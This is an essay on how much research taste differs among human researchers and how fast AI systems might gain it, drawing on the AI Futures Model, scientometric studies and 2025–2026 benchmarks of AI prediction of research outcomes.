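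In the AI Futures Model, the median researcher has a taste of 1. Taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has a taste of 3.7. On a normal curve this person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Someone who is *s* standard deviations above the median therefore has a taste of

$$T = 3.7^{\,s/3.1}$$

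Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, wherever on the scale it falls.

| Standard deviations above the median | Taste compared with the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 |
| 9.3 | 51 |

The superintelligent AI researcher belongs at roughly nine standard deviations, which gives a taste of about 45. More exactly, if the best human is at 3.1 and the AI's lead over the best human is twice as large, the AI is at 9.3. Its taste is then about 50, or 14 times the best human's. The corresponding factor in AI 2027 was about 10, so the new scale gives a similar result by a different method.

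The critic said he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. Lifland replied that the model also caps taste, and that each further standard deviation adds less than the exponential formula implies as taste approaches the cap. The formula would give 45 or 50 only without the cap. Lifland considers the exponential a good approximation around the human range.

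Lifland pointed to a survey of 12 people as evidence for that. If the exponential is right, taste should rise by the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. With the model's numbers, a researcher at the 90th percentile should have 1.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the best in a thousand should have about 2.2 times the 90th-percentile researcher's.

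The survey answers fitted this well. The ratio between the two rates of increase, which would be 1 for a perfect fit, had a median of 1.01 if the respondents were comparing people in a group of 1,000 and 0.95 if the group was 100. Lifland warned against relying heavily on the result. The twelve respondents' impressions might show roughly how taste rises among the researchers they know, but they had no experience of anyone at six or nine standard deviations.

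### What a given amount of taste does for a laboratory

The model calculates a laboratory's research effort by multiplying its taste by its *experiment throughput*, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Lifland told AXRP that taste is like a multiplier on experiment compute.

The formula gives taste more weight than that comparison suggests. When calculating throughput, the model raises compute to the power of 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns. Ten times the compute therefore yields at most 4.5 times the research effort, even with unlimited coding labour, while ten times the taste yields ten times the effort.

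The model also treats a laboratory's taste as the average of its members' taste. If AI systems replace everyone whose taste is worse than theirs, the model's numbers imply the following gains.

| Taste of the AI | Laboratory's average taste, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile of human researchers | 1.04 times |
| Median | 1.12 times |
| One standard deviation above the median | 1.46 times |
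| 99.9th percentile | 3.4 times |

AI systems with mediocre taste hardly help, and the gains become large only when they start to outdo most of the staff.

The critic doubted that averaging is the right way to combine people's taste, because the best researchers can set directions for everyone else. In a laboratory of a thousand, the top three supply about 1% of the total taste, so the average would fall by less than 1% if they left. That can't be right if the other 997 work on projects those three chose.

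Lifland largely accepted the point. The smallest fix would be to replace the mean with another way of combining people's research taste. The team had planned to do this but ran out of time. A more realistic model would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls, which he thought would be pretty complicated.

The correction would probably lower the forecast gain from AI systems that match the best humans. If leaders already spread their taste through the laboratory, today's research is better directed than the average researcher's taste implies, and raising everyone else's taste would add less. AI 2027 took the square root of 6.25 to account for this. Doing the same here would reduce the gain from 3.4 times to about 1.9. Improvements beyond the best human would still add as much as before, because no leader could already be supplying them.

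Lifland added that the model doesn't really cover how human and AI taste might complement each other. Suppose an AI has poor judgment overall but reliably notices when a promising result comes from a bug. A good researcher working with it might waste far fewer experiments, but in the model the AI counts as a weak researcher and contributes almost nothing. The gains in the first two rows of the table could therefore be too low.

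### The taste slope

To forecast progress, the model also needs to know how quickly AI systems move up the scale. The *taste slope* is the number of standard deviations an AI's taste gains for a given increase in effective compute. Each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so taste grows as a power of effective compute:

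$$T \propto E^{m}$$

Here *E* is effective compute, and *m* is the number of doublings in taste per doubling of *E*. In Lifland's median settings, *m* is 0.248, so ten times the effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8. Going from the median researcher to the best in a thousand takes about 200 times as much effective compute. Going from there to a superintelligent AI researcher takes roughly another 40,000-fold increase, without accounting for the upper limit. For comparison, effective compute increases 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the model.

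The forecast also depends on how good AI taste is when AI systems become able to do all of a company's coding. Kokotajlo checked this starting level in a run with his own settings. When AI made coding about ten times as fast, in 2030, its taste matched that of the median researcher at an AI company, which sounded about right to him.

Lifland's team had no direct measurements of the slope, so they looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other metrics and assumed that taste would behave similarly. Skills with good historical data tend to be easy to score, and AI systems may improve faster at those than at choosing research directions, where feedback can take years.

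Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute. This reader argued that taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and that these rules lose value as the field moves into new territory. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a good start, but it would then need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its judgment up to date. If so, the slope would depend on how many experiments a laboratory runs and how much its AI systems learn from each, and it could fall when experiments become the bottleneck.

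The forecast time from full automation of coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to the choice of slope, partly because the slope helps determine whether better taste can keep speeding up its own improvement. Lifland and his colleagues attribute most of the difference between the takeoff forecasts of AI 2027 and the newer model to how quickly AI taste improves. They attribute little of it to the gap between median and top researchers, which they had surveyed people about.

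Three months after releasing the newer model, the AI Futures Project, which made both models, reported that its timelines had shortened. It tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. Lifland told AXRP that the rate at which taste improves "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". He suggested testing how well AI systems predict experimental results or come up with research ideas, and thought the systems were already good enough, or soon would be, for such tests to be useful.

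## How much do human researchers differ, and how much of the difference is taste?

Scientists differ enormously in how much they publish and how often others cite them. Research on scientific careers can show how large these differences are, roughly how much of them taste could explain, and therefore whether the forecasters' factor of about 3 to 4 between the best and the median researcher is plausible.

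### The spread in output

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and of a smaller group of physicists, and found the rule now named after him. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) states that the number of authors with *n* publications is about 1/*n*^*a* of the number with one, where *a* is often nearly 2. If the rule held exactly with *a* at 2, there would be 25 authors with two papers and one with ten for every hundred with a single paper. Overall, 61% of authors would publish once and about 6% would publish ten times or more.

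Lotka's law is least trustworthy for the most productive authors, who matter most here. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) found that Lotka had removed a lot of data from the top end of his distribution. He had also judged the fit by how closely the points on a logarithmic plot followed a straight line, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable.

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) used a far larger sample, 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. They counted each person's articles in the field's five leading journals from January 2000 to June 2009. A Pareto curve fitted the counts better than a normal curve in all 54 fields. In agriculture, for example, a normal curve would put about 35 of the 25,006 researchers more than three standard deviations above the mean, which meant ten or more articles. The actual number was 460.

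Some of this spread has little to do with individual ability. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author of an article full credit, so the head of a large laboratory could be credited with dozens of papers whose experiments other people chose. They also compared researchers who started in 2008, and so had only a year and a half to publish, with people who had been active for the full nine and a half years.

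They also compared only two curves, and a bad fit for the normal curve doesn't make the Pareto curve right. Five years later, Aguinis and two other colleagues, Joo and Bradley, compared seven distributions in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. They used 229 samples of people's output in occupations from film directing to grocery checking. A distribution with an exponential tail, in which extremely high output is rarer than under a Pareto curve, best described 75% of the samples.

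### Small advantages that multiply

The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He contrasted this with simpler tasks, such as running a mile, where people differ much less. He proposed an explanation for the gap in publishing that doesn't require anyone to be extreme at anything.

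Shockley's explanation was that a paper is the product of several abilities. The researcher has to think of a good problem, make headway on it, notice when a result is worthwhile, and know when to stop and write it up. She then has to write well enough, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the revisions. If output depends on the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50% better at each of them produces

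$$1.5^8 \approx 26$$

times as much. When many independent factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and sums of many independent numbers tend towards a normal distribution. Output therefore tends towards a lognormal distribution, even if each separate ability follows an ordinary bell curve.

Three of Shockley's eight abilities count as taste in the forecasters' sense: finding the problem, recognising a worthwhile result, and deciding when to stop. Being 50% better at those three multiplies output by about 3.4. This is close to the forecasters' figure only because Shockley happened to use 50% in his illustration. But his example shows how one researcher could produce 26 times as much as another while having only three or four times as much taste.

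The same reasoning can start from the gap he observed. If a fiftyfold difference between the fastest and slowest researchers splits evenly over the eight abilities, each contributes a factor of about 1.6, and the three to do with taste together contribute 4.3. If the median researcher sits halfway between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale, the fastest are about seven times as productive as the median and have about twice the taste. The even split is a guess, and persistence could easily account for more of the gap in paper counts than judgment does.

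Luck can produce the same distribution. Suppose equally able researchers start with the same output. Each year, depending on a coin toss, a researcher either gains students and grants and her output rises by half, or loses them and it falls by a third. After eight years, about one researcher in 256 has had only good years and publishes about 26 times as much as at the start, while the median researcher's output is the same as when she began.

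Sociologists call this kind of process cumulative advantage. Multiplying abilities within one paper, as Shockley did, leads towards a lognormal distribution, and so does multiplying luck over a career, as in the coin-tossing example. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether the people at the top are better.

### A stable factor and a lot of luck

A skilled researcher's papers should keep doing well, which one-off luck would not produce. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the careers of 2,887 physicists, measuring a paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

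Sinatra and colleagues' main finding was that a physicist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers she publishes, from first to last. Physicists tend to have their biggest success early or in mid-career because that is when they publish most. The researchers got the same pattern when they shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers.

This result fits poorly with Neel Nanda's description of taste as something researchers learn over many years. If judgment steadily improved and made papers much better, a scientist's best papers should cluster towards the end of their sequence of papers. Taste may improve mostly before or during the first few papers, senior scientists may gain judgment but lose time for research, or the improvement may be too small to detect among the effects of luck.

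Sinatra and colleagues then tested whether luck alone could explain why some papers have more impact than others. In their *R-model*, every paper's impact is drawn from the same distribution, and physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model reproduced the random timing of a physicist's most-cited paper, but not how that paper's citations rise with the number and typical impact of her other papers.

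They therefore added a personal factor. In the *Q-model*, the impact of paper *a* by scientist *i* is

$$c_{i,a} = Q_i \, p_a$$

where *Q* stays the same for all of a scientist's papers and *p* is luck that differs from paper to paper. Both follow lognormal distributions. On the natural logarithmic scale, Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for *Q*.

The personal factor, *Q*, accounts for about 18% of the variance in the impact of single papers (0.21 out of 1.14), and luck accounts for the rest. Much of the luck averages out over a career. If you average the log impact of 20 papers by each scientist, the variance due to luck falls to about 0.05, and *Q* accounts for roughly 80% of the differences between scientists. A list of twenty papers is therefore much better evidence of a scientist's ability than a single success.

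*Q* was also stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, *Q* differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would explain. Ranking physicists by *Q* picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking by total citations, and much better than ranking by number of papers.

The variance of 0.21 gives a figure to set beside the forecasters' guesses. The best physicist in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so her *Q* is

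$$e^{3.1 \times \sqrt{0.21}} \approx 4.1$$

times the median. The AI Futures Model gives a researcher at the same rank 3.7 times the median taste. But *Q* measures citations per paper, and taste is at most one of the things that raise it.

### What the stable factor could contain

Sinatra and colleagues describe their model as if each scientist picked projects at random and then improved them by a personal factor *Q*. Taken literally, this would mean physicists don't differ in strategic taste, because they all choose at random from the same pool.

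Sinatra and colleagues' calculation can't separate taste from execution because it uses only citations. A scientist who always picks projects with twice the potential would have the same record as one who picks average projects and gets twice as much out of them. *Q* includes anything that raises the citations of all a person's papers in the same proportion, and the calculation treats anything that varies from paper to paper as luck, including a brilliant choice that the scientist never repeats.

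*Q* could therefore reflect good taste, but also a well-equipped laboratory, a famous employer or a field with high citation rates. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how *Q* depends on education, institution, subfield or publishing habits, and that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected these factors. They found that leaving out any single collaborator hardly changed a physicist's *Q*, so one brilliant co-author is unlikely to explain a high *Q*, but a department full of good co-authors still could.

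Several critics reject the idea that *Q* measures talent. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) argues that any ability behind a high *Q* is more likely a talent for marketing than for doing better work. The essay responds to *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019), which extended the model to films, music and books, where promotion can plausibly sell a mediocre product.

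Another critique is that the way scientists cite could explain differences in citation counts without differences in talent. Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' lists. If so, a paper that gets a few early citations will get more, whatever its quality. The original copying model couldn't explain why some people repeatedly publish highly cited papers, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) presents a revised version that can, even if everyone is equally talented. This result shows only that differences in talent aren't necessary to explain the pattern.

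*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), a study of software developers' careers, also warns against reading the factor as a person's ability or quality. Among other reasons, it cites experiments by Salganik, Dodds and Watts on an artificial music market. When listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, popular songs became even more popular, and different songs became hits in different groups. Scientists see a similar signal in each paper's citation count.

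These objections apply more strongly to citations than they would to results at an AI company. A method that cuts the cost of training by 5% does so no matter who proposed it, and colleagues can check the saving. But reputation still influences who gets the chips to try an idea, so a company's own view of who has taste may also be partly circular.

There is also evidence that people vary more over time than a fixed *Q* suggests. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes streaks, starting at random points in a career, in which a person's best works come close together. Its model also reproduces the differences between scientists that the Q-model explains. A researcher on a streak may seem to have exceptional taste when she has found one rich topic and is working through it. Colleagues who name the best researcher in their company are probably thinking of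 someone on a streak.

### When a star scientist dies

If the best researchers' judgment also guides their collaborators, those collaborators should do worse without it. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tested this using the early, unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. Sudden deaths suit this test because they are unrelated to how the collaborators' work was going.

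The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The size of the drop depended more on how close their research topics were to the star's than on whether they worked in the same place as the star or knew the star well. This pattern fits the loss of a source of ideas better than the loss of an influential friend or a shared laboratory.

The effect is modest. If a few leaders supplied most of the judgment for everyone they worked with, losing one should have caused a drop of far more than 8%. But most of these collaborators ran their own laboratories and had other co-authors. An AI company in which one person decides how hundreds of people use the chips could suffer more from losing that person.

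*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Apparently some good directions had gone unexplored while the star was alive. This gives some support to the reduction Kokotajlo and Lifland made for an AI workforce of near-identical copies, because even excellent taste can crowd out alternatives when everyone shares it.

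### Can experts tell which projects will succeed?

Grant review tests taste more directly than publication counts do. Experts score proposals for research that nobody has done yet, and years later researchers can check how the funded projects turned out.

Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008 in *Big Names or Big Ideas*. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The relationship persisted after they controlled for the applicants' publication records, past grants and institutions. Reviewers therefore seem to have seen something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

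Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20%, since an agency with little money has to choose among proposals of roughly that standard. Within that group, a grant's score poorly predicted its productivity.

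*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) found no agreement between reviewers of the same application when 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications in a replica of the NIH process. All of the applications had already won funding, so the experiment tested distinctions among good proposals and doesn't show whether reviewers can spot a bad one.

These findings are compatible, because a weak relationship can be real across 130,000 projects and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. Both studies of outcomes also leave out the proposals that the NIH turned down, so they would understate reviewers' skill if reviewers are good at rejecting hopeless ideas.

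To estimate roughly how much such foresight helps, suppose the logarithms of projects' citation counts have a standard deviation of 1, about the same as for single papers in the physics data. A 15% loss per standard deviation of score then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between score and outcome. In the best-of-*T* calculation used earlier for a laboratory's experiments, choosing the top-scored of 100 candidates with that correlation gives about 1.5 times the value of a random choice, compared with 8.2 times for perfect foresight.

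That leaves a lot of room for someone with better judgment, but the forecasters' figure depends on how much researchers differ from each other, which these studies didn't measure. Suppose the median researcher at an AI company predicts the value of experiments with a correlation of 0.3, and everyone chooses among 100 candidates from the same pool. To get 3.25 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher by ranking alone, the best researcher would need a correlation of nearly 0.9. It is hard to believe that anyone predicts experimental results that well. With a correlation of 0.5, she would get only 1.6 times as much.

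A wider spread of values makes a large gap easier to reach. If the standard deviation of the candidates' log values is 2, a correlation of about 0.65 would be enough for a threefold gap. The best researcher may also think of candidates that the median researcher never would, and learn more from each result. Neither advantage requires skill at ranking. So a threefold gap is possible, but it would probably have to come from several parts of taste at once.

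Researchers at AI companies also have some advantages over grant reviewers. They choose among experiments they understand in detail, and many of those experiments produce results within days, so the researchers get far more practice at predicting which ones will work.

### What the pay of top AI researchers can show

AI companies have a financial reason to find out how much their researchers differ. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer, the New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. Ordinary researchers at these companies earn perhaps a hundredth as much.

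This is decent evidence that well-informed buyers think a few people are worth far more than their colleagues, but not that those people are a hundred times as good, because the value of judgment depends on how much money it directs. If a company spends $5 billion a year on experiment compute, and a researcher's choices make that compute 2% more productive, she is worth about $100 million a year to the company. Someone with the same skill and a tiny budget would be worth very little.

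Pay therefore rises with the size of the budget even when differences in skill stay the same. A company may also be paying for what a researcher knows about a rival's methods, for the colleagues who will follow her, or to keep her away from a competitor. Executives may also misjudge researchers, since they rely largely on past successes, and in the physics data a single success is mostly luck.

Companies would have little reason to compete for particular researchers at these prices if researchers hardly differed in taste, skill and inside knowledge. But the 2% example shows that a very small advantage can justify an enormous salary, so we can't tell from pay whether the gap in taste is twofold or fourfold.

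### Is a factor of 3 to 4 reasonable?

The physics data allow a rough comparison with both of the forecasters' survey answers, 6.25 for researchers' overall performance and 3.25 for taste alone. Sinatra and colleagues also estimated how much physicists' paper counts differ, and found that those with a high *Q* write slightly more papers. Multiplying a physicist's number of papers by their *Q* gives a measure of total career impact with the luck removed.

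| Compared with the median | Best in 100 | Best in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* (impact per paper) | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Total impact (papers times *Q*) | 7.2 | 14 |
| Typical *Q* of someone at that rank in total impact | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Taste in the AI Futures Model | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The last two rows differ partly because the person who achieves the most rarely has the best judgment. A physicist who ranks first in a thousand for total impact typically has about three times the median *Q* and writes four to five times the median number of papers. If survey respondents think of their company's star researcher when they estimate the value of taste, they may credit her judgment with some of what she achieves by working fast.

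The forecasters' numbers are therefore about as large as the whole stable difference in impact per paper. They would be right if nearly all of that difference were taste. If taste accounts for half of the variance in log *Q*, and skill at experiments, writing, reputation and institution account for the rest, the best researcher in a thousand has 2.7 times the median taste. If taste accounts for a quarter, the figure is 2.0. The figure falls slowly because the gap depends on the square root of the variance, so a factor of 2 is easy to defend even if taste is a minor part of *Q*.

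The true figure could be higher, because citations may understate how much the best work is worth. If a paper with twice the citations is typically four times as valuable, every factor in the table has to be squared, and the advantage from taste would be fourfold even if taste accounted for only a quarter of the variance in *Q*. The sample may also understate the differences in taste, because Sinatra and colleagues included only physicists who had kept publishing for at least 20 years, and people with very poor judgment had presumably left by then.

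AI companies select their staff too, so physicists with long careers are a fairer comparison than all physicists. Very strict selection could make the gap smaller at a company than in the physics sample, because the median employee would already have good taste.

On this evidence, 3 to 4 is possible but somewhat high for taste alone, and 2 to 3 would be a better central guess. The bigger weakness is that the figure rests on colleagues' impressions and an analogy with citations. Measuring taste properly would require giving many researchers the same problem, engineering help and amount of compute, and seeing how far each gets.

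## Can AI systems tell good research ideas from bad ones before the results are in?

A program usually passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a company can train an AI system on millions of coding attempts and reward the ones that work. Choices about what to research are much harder to score. A team that spends three months studying how to order training data finds out how that direction turned out, but not what it would have found by studying something else. The result also depends partly on luck. In the physics careers described earlier, luck accounted for about four fifths of the variance in the impact of individual papers, so an AI system rewarded for the success of one paper would mostly learn from noise.

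### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the first superhuman coder might still lack before it became a superhuman AI researcher. For each possible gap, they guessed how long human researchers would take to close it without AI help.

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
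| Training environments that need no more compute than those for coding | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Training environments that need substantially more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The first case could happen if coding skill carries over to research. Great engineers and great scientists may share habits, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

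The two middle cases add up to 55%. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Here the tasks might be replicating a paper with a team of AI coders or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. Such training could be expensive because a single attempt might be a large research project.

In the last case, better tasks would not be enough. Current methods might not be able to teach AI systems to learn from very few examples, which research may require, or they may only work where there is a clear right answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would take years rather than decades to solve, and point to the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, two game-playing systems about six years apart. The comparison is not very reassuring, because research choices lack the clear outcomes that games have.

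These probabilities are guesses, but researchers have since tested whether AI systems can pick out good ideas and whether training on existing records helps. To determine which ideas are good, they have used experimental results, expert opinion, the later behaviour of the field, and evaluations by other AI models.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, for example two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. The task was to predict, from a description of each method, which one had done better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

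Without special training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right. Other leading models of the time did about as well, even when they could look up related papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs, which raised its accuracy to 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45% to 53.7%, which suggests that no simple cue in the pairs reveals the answer.

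The gain came from training on outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning for correct predictions, it scored 48%. The model trained on outcomes seems to have learned something closer to intuition than to explicit reasoning.

This result fits the cases where AI systems mainly lack suitable training material. Predicting results was one of the tasks Kokotajlo and Lifland had imagined, and a few thousand examples from old papers were enough to make a large difference.

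The untrained models may have been somewhat better at picking the winner than the 51.9% score indicates. Wen and colleagues showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. Some of the gain from training could therefore come from greater consistency.

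For a human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The best expert on each topic averaged 60%, although Wen and colleagues chose these experts by their scores on the same pairs.

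The system got only seven more pairs right than the experts' majority vote, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The experts also hardly agreed with each other. An individual expert's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, but if five people answered by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 69% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it.

These scores can be converted into the correlations used earlier to estimate what a laboratory gains from choosing among experiments. If predicted and true values are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and the pairs are random, the chance of putting a pair in the right order is

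$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation between prediction and truth. The last column below gives the expected value of the top-ranked of 100 candidates, relative to an average one, when log values have a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Pairs right | Correlation | Value of top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | About 0 | 1.0 |
| Best expert on each topic | 60% | 0.31 | 2.1 |
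| Trained system, same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Trained system, all test pairs | 77% | 0.75 | 5.2 |

Accuracy would probably be lower in a real laboratory, because Wen and colleagues dropped ties, and pairs with a winner are easier to judge. Even so, modest differences in accuracy could matter. On the 45 pairs, ranking candidates with the trained system instead of the best expert would make the top choice about a third more valuable.

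Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, that NLP researchers had carried out for an earlier study. The system can't have seen the results, and it got 63.6% right. That figure is a better guide than 77% to how the system would do inside a company, though 35 ideas leave a wide margin of error. Published ideas may be easier to judge because their authors already know what worked when they describe them.

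Experimental results are the most objective standard, but they measure only part of research taste. They can show which of two methods scores higher, but not whether either was worth testing. A laboratory may also learn more from a surprising failure than from a small success.

### Agreeing with experts

Experts can consider whether a problem matters, which a benchmark score does not measure. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, most of which it had derived from real project proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

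Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. This rate would not rise if the members of each pair had merely persuaded each other.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

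The improvement in agreement from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues describe compares all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion did not raise overall agreement. It may have helped people recognise when their confidence was justified, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and often only an experiment could settle the disagreement.

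For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

On its own, 60% is weak evidence that any model has this skill. If 19 models each guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best score would be about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is stronger evidence. Its accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

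Some of the errors had little to do with research judgment. Models tended to prefer the proposal that better answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Better prompts or training might fix both problems without teaching a model anything about AI safety.

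Training a model on a particular person's ratings seems to work much better. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They then trained a separate copy of one model on each rater's scores and tested whether each copy could predict which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher.

| Whose ratings the model learned from | Pairs right for researcher 1 | Pairs right for researcher 2 |
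|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two people's ratings were almost interchangeable as training material, while the language models' ratings were much less useful. A company that used one AI system's ratings to train another could therefore end up with a system whose taste its researchers don't share. But the ideas came from five language models of very different ability, so the trained copies may partly have learned to recognise ideas from the stronger models.

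Gu and colleagues also used these predictions as rewards to train a small model to write ideas for each researcher. The researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, but both results are consistent with chance.

Experts can be wrong, as the 48.9% in the outcome test suggests, and a model trained to agree with them would learn their blind spots too. It might become more reliable than any one expert by averaging out their individual errors, but to go far beyond them, it would probably have to learn from something other than their opinions, such as the results of a very large number of experiments.

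### Anticipating what the field will cite or pursue

Citations provide far more training data than expert ratings, at almost no cost. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted from short summaries which of 38 reinforcement learning papers would gather citations fastest. All three were about equally bad at it.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on an easier version of the task. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one paper. The training rewarded it for picking the more cited one.

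Training raised the best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a stronger general model, scored 81.6% without this training, about one point lower. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after those in its training data. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics and mathematics.

Some of the models' improvement came from learning to ignore the order of the papers. Tong and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it in both orders. The smallest model's score rose from 5.3% before training to 61.9% afterwards. A score as low as 5.3% means its answers had almost always been inconsistent, so much of the gain had nothing to do with scientific taste.

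Tong and colleagues then used one of these judges to train a model to propose ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote several follow-up ideas and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time.

But when the judge had not been trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73% of the time against the same untrained version. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning which ideas language models rate highly, and a smaller part from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether any would have worked.

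Citations are also a poor guide to what an AI company needs. Papers on popular subjects and widely used tools get more citations, so predicting citations partly means knowing what is fashionable. A method that halves a company's training costs gets no citations if the company keeps it secret.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead compared AI agents' research proposals with researchers' later work. They gave the agents a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 in each of four areas, including code generation and automated research, and the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The later work consisted of papers that people in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

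To compare ideas, a language model broke each paper or proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It then checked which parts of each human paper also appeared in similar proposals, and rarer matches counted for more. Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other the same way to get a human baseline.

The agents reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. They found the same problems and motivations as people far more often than the same approaches and plans. Even with up to 17 times as many agents, they remained far below the human level.

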